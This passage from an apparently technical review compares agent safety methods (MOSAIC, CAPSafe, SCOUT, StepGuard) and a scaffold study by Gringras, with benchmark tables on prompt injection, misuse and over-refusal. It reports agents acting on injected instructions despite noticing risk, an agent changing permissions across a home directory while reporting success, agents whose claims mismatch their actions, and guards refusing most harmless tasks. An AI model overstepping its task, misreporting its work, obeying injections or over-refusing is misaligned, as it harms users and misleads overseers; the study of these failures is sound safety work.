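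The baseline refusal rate of zero is misleading too. GPT-5 scored 68% on harmless tasks and only 11% on the matching harmful ones, which would be odd if it had attempted all of them. Under MOSAIC, the harmful tasks it did not refuse had an average harm score of 57%. If the harmful tasks it attempted at baseline had a similar average, an overall score of 11% implies that it effectively declined about 81% of the baseline harmful tasks. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 54%, close to the 49% refusal rate that *AgentHarm* measured. These estimates are rough, because the tasks a model still attempts under MOSAIC aren't a random sample, but they suggest that the agents declined far more baseline tasks than the count of formal refusals shows.

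The results for the open models support this reading. All three already refused most harmful tasks, and MOSAIC changed their harm scores by −9, −1 and +3 points.

The paper describes MOSAIC as preserving performance on harmless tasks, and for GPT-4o and GPT-5 it cites completion rates from another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. On AgentHarm's harmless tasks, however, GPT-4o's overall score fell by 19 points and GPT-5's by 13, mostly because they refused more often. Phi-4 had been refusing too many harmless tasks, so its score on them improved, but its harm score also rose.

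The paper also compares MOSAIC with a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained without the separate safety check. This comparison comes closer to isolating the check's effect, because both versions had the refusal tool.

| Measure | One general thinking block | Separate safety check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 59% | 87% |
| Harm score | 12% | 9% |
| Harm score on tasks not refused | 28% | 52% |
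| Harmless tasks refused | 7% | 15% |
| Score on harmless tasks not refused | 42% | 61% |
| Success of injections in the user's prompt | 49% | 42% |
| Success of injections in tool results | 24% | 33% |

The refusal rate on harmful tasks was 28 points lower for the version without the check, but the harm score was only 3 points higher. That version seems to have been less capable, since it also did worse on the harmless tasks it attempted. If it had completed harmful tasks as fully as the version with the check, its harm score would have been about 21% instead of 12%. The separate check may therefore matter more for preventing misuse than the difference in harm scores suggests.

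Injections in tool results succeeded more often when the agent had the check. The paper's detailed results clearly show this increase, although its discussion says the opposite.

With the general thinking block, the model was still instructed to evaluate safety on every turn and was allowed to do so inside the block. The comparison is therefore between a separate, labelled safety check and one mixed into general thinking, in two separately trained versions of one small model.

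### Reviewing a whole plan before it runs

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested reflection on household plans in a text simulator. The 243 tasks take place in homes with an average of 12 potential hazards each, such as a metal spoon already inside the microwave. The model writes a complete plan, and in the reflection condition it then has to identify hazards and revise the plan before anything runs. The model can remove a hazard or choose a safer object. A rule-based checker looks for hazards during and after the simulated run.

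The reflection prompt also includes safety guidelines and examples of safe plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of hazard-free plans rose from 31.3% with the basic prompt to 72.4% with reflection, but the guidelines and examples alone raised it to 60.9%. A fair estimate is therefore that reflection added 11.5 of the 41 points. The table includes this narrower comparison for six of the nine models.

| Model | Plans without hazards | Tasks completed | Completed without hazards |
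|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9% → 72.4% | 82.3% → 78.6% | 53.5% → 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.4% → 84.8% | 93.8% → 90.1% | 76.1% → 78.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% → 60.5% | 71.6% → 67.9% | 41.6% → 44.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.9% → 70.0% | 79.8% → 60.9% | 53.1% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% → 50.8% | 53.1% → 51.2% | 31.3% → 30.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.2% → 43.2% | 22.6% → 18.9% | 15.6% → 10.7% |

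Reflection raised the share of hazard-free plans in eight of the nine models and lowered task completion in all nine. On average, the hazard-free share rose by 3.7 points and completion fell by 5.1. The share of tasks that were both safe and complete rose in four models and fell in five, with an average gain of 0.4 points.

The combined measure of safety and completion is the most useful one, because a failed plan can look safe. With the basic prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemini 3 Pro both produced hazard-free plans in 37.4% of tasks, but Qwen completed only 30% of tasks and Gemini completed 93.4%. Reflection raised GPT-5-mini's safety by 9 points but lowered its task completion by 19 points, so it completed fewer tasks safely than without reflection.

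Claude's results are the best evidence in this experiment that reviewing a plan can help. The share of tasks it completed without causing a hazard rose by 10 points, while its overall completion rate fell by 4 points. However, no condition gave the models a second attempt without asking about hazards, so some of the change could come from rewriting the plan. The simulator also gives the model a perfect description of the home in advance. An office agent may not know that the retention policy exists, and it won't find out by rereading its plan.

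### Review in a separate call

A separate reviewer can investigate what the agent did. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a two-stage review for agents that operate a desktop computer. In the first stage, the reviewer has no tools. It reads the user's request, the initial screenshot and the list of actions, and writes down up to eight safety points to check. In the second stage, it uses tools to inspect files, settings and past screenshots, and decides whether the run was unsafe.

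In one case, a user asked the agent to change the permissions of files in the current directory tree and "any related parent directories". The agent changed the permissions of every file in the home directory. It reported success, and the files the user had named did have the correct permissions. The reviewer inspected the machine and found that the agent had also changed the permissions on stored credentials and made some programs non-executable. A reviewer that saw only the request and the agent's final message would probably have missed this.

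Chen and colleagues used these reviews in a Reflexion-style experiment with harmless requests that can lead agents to cause unintended harm. If the reviewer judged a run unsafe, the scaffold added the reviewer's objections to the agent's instructions, reset the computer and let the agent try again, up to twice. The share of unsafe final runs fell from 30.2% to 17.2%. In a preliminary version, the reviewer instead checked each proposed action and blocked those it judged unsafe, and the share of unsafe runs was 19.8%.

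These percentages fit a test set of 116 tasks, with 35 unsafe runs without review, 20 with retries and 23 with blocking. Treating the conditions as independent gives a rough 95% interval of 2 to 24 percentage points for the reduction in unsafe runs from retries. Retries and blocking differ by only three tasks, so the experiment doesn't show which works better. Task completion stayed between 43.1% and 50.0% across the retry conditions, and retries didn't consistently lower it. Chen and colleagues don't give a completion rate for blocking in their account of that experiment.

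The agent and the reviewer both ran on Qwen3.6-35B, so the improvement did not require a stronger model. The reviewer had a separate prompt, its own tools and access to the computer after the run, so the result is not evidence that an agent would improve by simply rereading its own work. SCOUT's feedback produced the lowest unsafe rate among the feedback sources that Chen and colleagues compared, which suggests that the quality of the review matters.

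Retries can reduce the final harm rate even if the agent learns nothing from the feedback. Suppose each attempt independently has a 30.2% chance of being unsafe, and the reviewer catches 60% of unsafe attempts and never objects to a safe one. With two retries and no feedback, about 15% of final runs would be unsafe. This calculation is too optimistic because in practice the same tasks are likely to go wrong repeatedly, but it still shows why a tester needs an arm that resets and retries without telling the agent what was wrong.

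More importantly, the 17.2% figure covers only the final attempt, and an office can't be reset after a harmful first attempt. The blocking result, though preliminary, is therefore more relevant to irreversible actions.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model of the same name that checks each call before it runs. The model is small, with 4 billion parameters, and its input is the request, the available tools, the earlier actions and results, and the proposed call. Zheng and colleagues placed it and several other guards in front of the same agent, which again ran on Qwen3.6-35B. Each cell below gives the attack success rate or harm score, then the share of harmless tasks completed.

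| Guard | AgentDyn | AgentDojo | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% / 73.3% | 25.1% / 89.7% | 22.8% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained as a guard | 15.7% / 70.0% | 12.3% / 93.0% | 14.0% / 67.3% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 20.0% / 70.0% | 18.1% / 85.3% | 1.3% / 18.7% |
| TS-Guard | 13.8% / 70.0% | 6.2% / 92.8% | 5.4% / 58.4% |
| StepGuard | 9.3% / 66.7% | 1.2% / 90.7% | 3.4% / 52.8% |

The paper's main result is that StepGuard reduced attack success by 77.3% and task completion by 2.8 points, averaged over the two prompt-injection benchmarks. On AgentHarm, which tests misuse, StepGuard reduced the harm score by 19.4 points but also reduced completion of harmless tasks by 18.1 points.

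In the untrained Qwen3-4B row, a small general model acting as the reviewer halved attack success on AgentDojo without lowering task completion. On AgentDyn, where agents have to adapt to what they find, it prevented only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Training made the guard much better at stopping attacks on both benchmarks. These results cover the benchmarks' existing attacks, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the guard.

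Checking every call added little time in this setting. StepGuard took about 0.6 seconds per call and 2.5 seconds per AgentDojo task, or 7% of the total time. SCOUT investigates more thoroughly and can take up to 20 turns after a run, or up to five turns for each proposed action in the blocking version.

### Why training gains don't show that a reflection prompt works

Developers can also train a model on examples of careful review, or reward it for runs in which it refused at the right time. SafeAgent (also known as AutoSafe) fine-tunes agents on synthetic safety data, according to *Learning When to Act or Refuse*. Such training may teach the model about new hazards, make it quicker to refuse or improve its use of tools, and any of these could reduce harm even if the agent wrote no reflection when it ran. The effect of reflection is also hard to isolate when a model is fine-tuned on its own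 reflections, because the training data also contains the actions and outcomes that the developer chose to keep.

In MOSAIC, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote the separate safety check on only 0.1% of AgentHarm turns after training. On Agent Security Bench, the success rate of injections in the user's prompt still fell from 46% to 29%, and the completion rate for harmless tasks rose from 44% to 85%. The paper attributes the better completion to shorter, more decisive reasoning. If the model skipped the check as often on Agent Security Bench as it did in AgentHarm, the check can't explain either improvement.

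The training reward mattered too. MOSAIC samples four runs of each task and has GPT-4o compare them in pairs, so that an early refusal can rank above a late one. When the researchers scored each run separately instead, Qwen2.5-7B's harm score was 14%, compared with 9% under the pairwise method, even though the agent still had the safety check. This 5-point difference is larger than the 3-point difference from removing the check. Each version has only one reported result, so it is uncertain which change has the larger effect, but the comparison shows how much the training method can affect the harm score when the reflection format stays the same.

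A tester can separate the effect of training from that of the reflection step by running the original and trained models, each with and without the step. Suppose the original model causes harm in 30% of runs without the step and 27% with it, while the trained model does so in 14% and 12%. Training reduces the rate by 15 or 16 percentage points, and the step reduces it by 2 or 3. Someone who compared only the original model without the step and the trained model with it would see an 18-point drop and might credit all of it to reflection.

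### Shared blind spots and approvals that follow the agent's own reasoning

A reviewer may repeat the mistake that led to the harmful action, especially if it runs on the same model. Review can still help in that case. In SCOUT, the same model carried out the task and reviewed it, and the reviewer caught enough unsafe runs to lower the final unsafe rate by 13 points.

The reviewer was much worse at detecting unsafe runs when Chen and colleagues removed the stage in which it lists risks without using tools, and asked it to do everything in one prompt. Its F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of unsafe runs caught, fell from 75.4 to 53.1 with GPT-5.6 Terra as the reviewer and from 54.5 to 12.5 with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.6 Terra also wrote an average of only 204 tokens of reasoning about the risks, down from 1,642.

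Tool access alone was not enough. VAGEN, another reviewer that can investigate the computer, scored 29.4 with GPT-5.6 Terra, while a reviewer that only read the actions and all the screenshots scored 69.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that VAGEN could investigate but did not identify what to look for. In the customer-records task, a reviewer with full access to the shared documents could still miss the retention policy if it never checked whether the law protects some of the records.

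To measure a shared blind spot directly, a tester can save a fixed set of harmful calls from several agents and have each model review all of them with the same prompt and evidence. If a model misses 40% of its own harmful calls but only 20% of those from other agents, and the calls are equally difficult to judge, it has a blind spot for its own calls. If it misses 40% of both, it is a weak reviewer in general, and switching to a different model of similar quality may not help.

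A review can also turn into an argument for what the agent already intends to do. An example from the MOSAIC version with one general thinking block shows how this might happen. The user wanted higher prices, and the agent found bread listed at $2. The agent then wrote that $3 was "within the allowed range" and unlikely to upset customers, although the product list showed only the current price. The text reads like a safety review but adds no evidence. One example doesn't show how often this happens.

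SCOUT's reviewer never sees the agent's reasoning, because the agent's claims about safety may be wrong. This is a sensible precaution, but the ablations don't measure its effect. A tester could show a reviewer the same calls with and without the agent's reasoning. If the reviewer approved more harmful calls when it saw the reasoning, that would be evidence that the reasoning misleads it. Harmless calls need the same comparison, since the reasoning may also keep the reviewer from rejecting them by mistake.

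### Recognising a risk and acting anyway

An agent can recognise a danger and still go ahead. The clearest evidence comes from prompt-injection tests by Bai and colleagues, where GLM-5.2's rates under OpenClaw imply that it both identified a concrete risk and carried out the attacker's goal in at least 46.9% of runs. Some of the warnings may have come after the harmful action, too late to prevent it. Nakash and colleagues saw the same behaviour in some ReAct agents.

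*CAPSafe* may be weaker evidence of a gap between recognising hazards and avoiding them than it first appears. Qwen3-32B recognised 91.8% of unsafe actions when Farag and colleagues asked about them one at a time, but only 50.8% of its plans were free of hazards after reflection. This doesn't prove that the model ignored risks it had noticed, because many small chances to miss a hazard could explain much of the difference. A model that independently avoids each of 12 hazards with 91.8% reliability would avoid all of them in only 36% of plans. That figure is not a prediction, since real plans don't involve every hazard and the hazards aren't independent.

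A tester can distinguish the two problems by recording, for each harmful call, whether the reviewer objected beforehand and whether the call then ran. If the reviewer rarely objects, it needs better evidence or a more specific question. If it often objects and the calls run anyway, the scaffold should block the call or ask a person to decide when the reviewer objects.

Blocking solves only the second problem. In SCOUT's preliminary test, it prevented only about a third of unsafe runs. In the rest, the reviewer may have missed a harmful action, or the harm may have come from a series of actions that each looked acceptable. To see whether agents get around a block, testers should let the run continue and check for the harmful outcome as well as the blocked call.

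### Blocking too much

Over-refusal is the best-documented drawback of reflection and review. Of all the guards, ShieldAgent-THU gave the agent the lowest harm score on AgentHarm (1.3%), but with it the agent completed only 18.7% of harmless tasks, so the harm score alone is not enough to compare guards.

Better training can reduce the problem. An early version of StepGuard was much more accurate on unsafe actions than on safe ones, so Zheng and colleagues gave more weight during training to whichever kind it was judging less accurately. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised task completion by 5.4 points on AgentDojo and 6.7 points on AgentDyn, while attack success rose by only 0.3 points on each. The large loss on AgentHarm remained, so the method did not remove the trade-off for misuse.

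The scaffold's response to an objection also matters. StepGuard's training data includes runs that stop at a risky action and others that recognise the risk and finish the task safely. In the customer-records task, stopping would protect the 90 records but leave the other 1,110 undeleted. Removing those 90 from the list and deleting the rest would avoid the harm and complete the task.

To compare two reviewers fairly, a tester can adjust how readily each one objects until the agent completes the same share of harmless tasks with both, then compare the harm rates. Suppose reviewer A cuts the harm rate from 40% to 10% and completion of harmless tasks from 90% to 60%, while reviewer B cuts them to 18% and 85%. If making reviewer A less strict raises completion to 85% and harm to 25%, reviewer B is the better choice at that level of usefulness.

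## Checking that a measured change is not produced by the scoring

Planning and review steps change what an agent writes as well as what it does, and that text can affect the score. Suppose an agent deletes protected customer records in 40% of runs, with or without a planning step. If a judge reading the transcripts misses 10% of these deletions when there is no planning step but 25% when a long plan comes first, the measured harm rate will be 36% without planning and 30% with it. Planning will seem to reduce harm by 6 percentage points, even though the agent deletes records equally often in both cases.

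Gringras examined this kind of error across 60,112 scored answers. The October 2026 revision of the study corrects several totals and drops some earlier claims, so the numbers in older summaries differ.

### How the study worked

Gringras pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses, main analysis and scoring rules before collecting data. This makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The study also lists its departures from the plan, such as adding a sixth model and using a different statistical model.

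The six models were DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They answered 2,617 items from four tests:

- BBQ has 800 multiple-choice questions about social bias.
- TruthfulQA has 817 multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions.
- The sycophancy test has 500 multiple-choice questions in which the user's opinions push the model towards agreement.
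- XSTest and OR-Bench together supply 500 prompts, of which a model should answer 375 and refuse 125.

Each model answered every item directly and through three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold let the model reason, use a calculator and a scratchpad, and search the prompt. In the critic scaffold, a second call to the same model reviewed the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first call could then revise the answer once. In map-reduce, one call split the task into sub-questions, separate worker calls answered them, and a final call, the reducer, combined the answers.

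This produced 62,808 answers. Gringras excluded 2,696, including 2,000 sycophancy answers that had come from an older Gemini model by mistake.

### Three ways to describe the difference

| Configuration | Safe answers | Risk difference in points (95% interval) | Number needed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | – | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | 133 |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | 119 |
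| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | 14 |

The risk difference is the change in the share of safe answers from the direct baseline. The number needed to harm comes from medicine, and here it is the average number of items that produce one additional unsafe answer:

NNH = 1 / |risk difference|

For map-reduce, the number needed to harm (NNH) is 1/0.073, or about 14. The NNH is easy to explain to someone deciding whether to use a scaffold, but it becomes unstable when the effect is small. ReAct's interval of −1.2 to −0.2 points corresponds to an NNH from 83 to 500. The meaning of "harm" also depends on the test. On TruthfulQA it means choosing a false answer, so an NNH of 14 here isn't comparable with an NNH for deleted records.

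Equivalence testing checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore. The tester first sets a margin, which in this study was 2 points in either direction. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out both a fall and a rise of 2 points or more. In practice, the 90% interval has to lie entirely inside the margin. ReAct's interval ran from −1.19 to −0.30 and the critic's from −1.37 to −0.28, so both scaffolds count as equivalent to direct answers. Both differences are also statistically significant, because the study had enough answers to detect effects smaller than its margin.

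A small test can have the opposite problem. If two arms each cause harm in 30 of 100 runs, the measured difference is zero, but its 90% interval extends about 11 points in each direction. That result is compatible with a large benefit or a large increase in harm. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Gringras attributes the claim of equivalence to registering the margin in advance. Someone who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can always make it wide enough to claim equivalence.

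Equivalence on average can also hide large effects on particular tests. The next table gives the change in points for each test, using only items answered in both conditions.

| Test | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Only four of these 12 differences meet the standard for equivalence. The critic's overall result is close to zero because its gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of its loss on BBQ. A different mix of questions would give a different average, so an agent tester should set separate margins for misuse, prompt injection and unintended harm.

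### A threshold instead of a gradient

Gringras had predicted that safety would decline steadily as scaffolds became more complex, in the order direct, ReAct, critic, map-reduce. The registered test for a trend was highly significant, but such a test can also be significant when only the last step differs. A second analysis, isotonic regression, fitted a curve that could fall or stay level but not rise. It showed nearly level safety across the first three configurations and then a drop at map-reduce.

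Map-reduce differs from the other scaffolds in more than complexity, because its workers received only their own sub-questions, which usually left out the answer options. The threshold therefore doesn't mean that agents become unsafe beyond a certain number of steps.

To find where the answer options disappeared, Gringras recorded the input to each call in 450 runs with three models. In map-reduce, signs of the options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the call that split the task, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, three of 148 to the second and five of 125 to the third. The reducer received the options in 75 of 150 cases, but it was combining answers from workers that had almost never received them.

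In a follow-up, Gringras gave every worker the options and an instruction to consider them. Five models answered 100 questions from BBQ and 100 from TruthfulQA. The recovery is the share of the map-reduce loss that this change removed.

| Model | Safe, direct | Safe, map-reduce | Safe, options restored | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
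| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options probably explain much of the loss for some models, but the exact shares are uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2's share runs from 4% to 67%. Restoring the options also changed the workers' prompts, so the remaining loss can't be attributed to worse reasoning. The earlier post called the scaffold finding "actually a format finding", but the revised study claims only that its comparisons can't divide the effect between format and reasoning.

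An agent can lose safety information in the same way. If a planner receives the retention policy but passes only "delete inactive customers in batches" to an executor, the executor may delete protected records that it would have kept if it had received the policy. Before attributing a failure to the planning step, a tester should check the saved inputs to see whether the policy, the user's request and any warnings reached the model that acted.

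### The same question in two formats

Because the answer options were lost, Gringras tested how much the answer format matters by itself. Five models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
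| Factual questions about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, a general knowledge test | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On sycophancy, the format also changed which model scored best. GPT-5.2 led Opus 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus led 75.0% to 60.0% in the open-ended version.

A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences combine the effects of format and scoring. A lenient judge could explain some of the gains. Equal leniency on every test probably wouldn't explain the whole pattern, because the MMLU score fell. But each test had its own judging instructions, so the leniency may have varied. The factual questions don't rule out leniency either, because there were only ten and the 95% interval for their difference runs from −16 to +15 points.

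Half of these answers came from a version of map-reduce in which every worker received the whole question. In multiple choice, this version and the direct calls each produced 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100. In the open-ended format, this version produced 837 and the direct calls produced 843. Extra calls therefore made little difference on average when no information was left out.

An agent test can present a list of actions to choose from, as in the simulations by Xu and colleagues, or it can give the agent tools and record what it does. With a list, the agent may choose a safe or harmful action it would not have thought of itself. All arms should therefore use the same format, preferably the one the agent will use in practice.

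### How a scorer can create a finding

An earlier version of the study used keywords to identify refusals in the XSTest and OR-Bench answers. The revised version uses Gemini 3 Flash as a judge, as originally registered. The two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

According to Gringras, the keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. It showed DeepSeek becoming 14.2 points less safe on borderline requests, while the judge's scores showed it becoming 3.6 points safer. It also flagged 160 of 407 worker calls for leaking information, while the judge flagged 18. The keyword scorer and the judge gave similar results only for the fall in over-refusal under map-reduce, at 15.3 and 13.7 points.

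The keyword scorer often mistook long, explanatory refusals for partial compliance. This error is a particular risk when testing planning and reflection, because these steps make an agent write more. Refusal counts can also mislead when agents have no refusal tool, as with MOSAIC's baseline agents, which therefore scored zero.

Using a language model as the judge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Opus 4.6 agreed with the Gemini judge on 94.7% of 3,451 sampled records. GPT-5.2 agreed much less, with a kappa of 0.49 on about 50 answers from the same test. That sample favored longer answers. No human rescored the answers without knowing their source, so any errors the judges share could have gone unnoticed.

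Programs that extract answers can make equally large errors. Some models mention several options before settling on one, so the study counts the last valid answer. This rule raised Llama 4's measured accuracy on one set of BBQ answers from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, another program accepted any single capital letter, so it counted the pronoun "I" as an answer. This error inflated the gap between two frameworks to 48 points, and the gap fell to 15 points after Gringras fixed the program.

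In the same side test, a formatting error left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts, so no model could choose "unknown" and the frameworks looked severely biased. Both errors produced results that could plausibly be explained by how the frameworks worked. Gringras found the errors by reading the prompts and answers, and notes that rerunning the analysis with different statistical choices had not revealed the extraction error.

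The scoring also needs a rule for unreadable answers. With ReAct, Gemini's share of safe multiple-choice answers fell by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but rose by 0.6 points when the analysis excluded them. Reporting both numbers shows how much of an apparent change comes from broken formatting.

### What the study found about reasoning and review

In one control, Gringras told five models to reason before answering 200 questions, but kept the answer options and did not split the task. The change in accuracy ranged from −0.4 points for DeepSeek to +5.5 for Gemini, while map-reduce lowered scores on the same questions by 5.5 to 30 points. Extra reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain the map-reduce loss. It may not have improved accuracy either, because even the largest gain, Gemini's, is within its margin of error, which is roughly 6 or 7 points if the two sets of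 answers are treated as independent.

The critic had a clearer effect. Some BBQ passages don't contain enough information to answer the question, so the right answer is "unknown". Others contain the answer. With the critic, accuracy on the first kind rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but on the second it fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. If the test had included only the first kind, the critic would have looked purely beneficial. A test of a safety reviewer likewise needs both harmful actions and harmless ones that resemble them.

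A second experiment varied the wording of the review. Six models answered 300 questions from each of two tests, first without review and then through three chains of four calls each. The chains differed only in the strength of the instruction to look for bias or misconceptions. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers with no review, then with minimal, moderate and aggressive review.

| Model | BBQ, review for bias | TruthfulQA, review for misconceptions |
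|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 96.3 / 95.0 / 93.7 / 94.0 | 98.3 / 97.7 / 98.3 / 98.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 / 94.0 / 94.7 / 89.7 | 92.7 / 92.3 / 94.3 / 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 / 89.3 / 85.7 / 79.7 | 90.7 / 86.3 / 88.7 / 93.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.3 / 91.0 / 83.3 / 79.0 | 79.7 / 79.7 / 82.3 / 91.7 |
| Llama 4 | 92.0 / 93.0 / 92.0 / 87.7 | 69.0 / 79.3 / 82.7 / 87.7 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 88.7 / 89.3 / 78.7 / 66.7 | 83.7 / 79.7 / 84.3 / 90.0 |

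Aggressive review lowered every model's BBQ score and raised its TruthfulQA score. On the BBQ passages that stated the answer, it increased the average share of "unknown" responses from 9.4% to 31.6%. The models had become more cautious about bias, even on passages where "unknown" was the wrong answer.

Gringras concludes that the effect comes from the prompt's content, not the number of calls. The BBQ results support this, since minimal review changed no score by more than 4 points. On TruthfulQA, however, Llama 4 gained 10.3 of its 18.7 points from minimal review alone, so extra calls with nearly neutral wording can affect some models' scores. These results are descriptive, because Gringras did not run the statistical tests registered for this experiment.

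Adding an agent to judge the bias checker's objections might correct some of this excessive caution. In a small test with DeepSeek, doing so raised accuracy on 150 BBQ questions from 80.7% to 88.7%. The added agent reversed 26 of 29 wrong corrections and introduced no new errors, though Gringras cautions that this may not account for the whole improvement.

The same scaffold can also have opposite effects on different models. Under map-reduce, Opus's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average across five models rose by only 0.4 points. One possible cause is that the sub-questions sometimes repeated the user's political views or other opinions. This happened in 50.4% of Opus's runs and 25.8% of Llama 4's, and both models gave non-sycophantic answers less often when it did. The runs with and without repeated opinions involved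 different questions, so this doesn't prove that repeating the opinions caused the sycophancy.

In one of the study's headline comparisons, the choice of test explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5%. This is easy to misread because the scaffold's share reflects average effects, in which these opposing gains and losses cancel. The test's share partly reflects differences in what the tests measure and how hard they are. Direct answers were safe 90.8% of the time on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy, and such a difference would exist even if the scoring were perfect.

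### Why these numbers don't transfer to harmful tool calls

All four tests score answers to questions or prompts. None measures whether an agent deletes records, sends private data or obeys an injected instruction. Even the ReAct scaffold was close to ordinary prompted reasoning, since only 3,517 of the 14,441 runs with available records included a tool call, and the tools had no outside effects. Its near-zero average effect is therefore weak evidence about ReAct agents that can take real actions. The AI-for-Science study also judged text, but it did use requests for dangerous help.

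Claude Opus 4.6 was both a tested model and the main model used to help build the evaluation pipeline, so small choices about prompts and answer extraction could have favored it. With Opus excluded, the map-reduce loss shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant. Gringras calls for an independent replication that uses another model to build the pipeline.

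### Checking what the agent actually did

When an agent acts on a database, the tester can inspect the database instead of relying on the agent's account. In the customer-records task, the simplest check is whether all 90 protected records still exist after the run. τ-bench, a test of simulated customer-service agents, uses a strict version of this method. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) explains that τ-bench computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the final database and compares it with the hash of the correct result. This works for measuring task success but can't separate harm from other errors, because an agent that deletes one protected record and an agent that overlooks one inactive record would both fail. A harm check should look up the protected records individually.

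Scoring agents from their transcripts can miss a substantial amount of harm. *REDAgentBench* (2026) tests agents in simulated workspaces, email, browsers and banks. According to a developer's summary, the measured harm rate was 7.7 to 11.7 points lower when judged from the transcript than when judged from the state of the environment. In a joint exercise with another institute, Singapore AISI (2026), a government AI safety institute, found mismatches between what agents claimed and what they did. The agents often completed tasks but read unnecessary data or sent information to the wrong people along the way.

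Checking the final state works only if the simulated tools do what they report. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audited agent benchmarks for tools that report success without making the change, and confirmed seven tool defects. If a simulated delete tool returns "1,200 records deleted" but leaves the database unchanged, a state check will score a harmful agent as safe. Before the experiment, the tester should call every tool directly and compare the environment before and after each call.

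Other harms leave the database unchanged even when the tools work. *ActBench* (2026) therefore scores the whole run, since an agent can finish a harmless task correctly and disclose protected data on the way. The tester needs different evidence for different events:

| Event in the customer-records task | Evidence to check | How other evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a protected record | Database and recycle bin after the run | The final message may report only success |
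| The agent emails customer data to an outsider | Log of outgoing mail | The database stays the same |
| The database blocks a harmful deletion | Log of attempted tool calls | The final state hides the attempt |
| The agent deletes a record and later restores it | Tool log and saved copies of the database | The final state looks untouched |
| The agent refuses the task | Transcript and tool log | A crashed run leaves the same final state |

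Fixed rules can also mark successful runs as failures. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic scoring with expert labels on more than 1,300 runs by web agents and found that rule-based checks rejected many valid runs. If planning leads an agent to complete a harmless task in an unusual but correct way, a rule that rejects the run will make planning appear to reduce usefulness. The tester should therefore read a sample of the harmless-task runs scored as failures in each arm.

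Some questions still need a judge, such as whether a recipient had any right to the data. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites about 90% agreement with human experts for judges that examine the request, the run and the result, compared with about 70% for simple judging prompts. Even a judge with high average agreement can distort a comparison of scaffolds, because its errors may differ between arms. Gringras removed signs of the scaffold from the answers before the judge saw them. For an agent, the tester can give the judge the tool calls, results and final state without the plan or review text. People can then label a random sample from each arm without knowing which arm it came from.

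Those labels also allow a correction. If the judge detects a share s of harmful runs and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the harm rate it reports is:

H(reported) = s × H + f × (1 − H)

Solving for the true rate gives:

H = (H(reported) − f) / (s − f)

In the example of the judge misled by long plans, f is zero and s is 0.90 for the plain loop and 0.75 for the planning agent. Correcting the reported rates of 36% and 30% gives 40% for both, so the apparent benefit of planning disappears. Errors in the estimates of s and f carry over into the corrected rates, so a small labelled sample adds uncertainty.

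Finally, the tester should count crashed and unfinished runs separately and give the number of runs behind every percentage. In the summary of *REDAgentBench*, one model caused harm 1,014 times under the Codex scaffold and 1,001 times under OpenClaw, with reported rates of 61.1% and 66.6%. The Codex rate matches the full set of 1,661 cases, but the OpenClaw rate implies only about 1,503. If the other 158 or so runs failed, OpenClaw looks worse only because the calculation excluded them. Over all 1,661 cases, its rate would be 60.3%, slightly below Codex's. The difference could also be a reporting error, which readers could check if the table gave the number of valid runs.

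## Setting permissions, step limits and human approval

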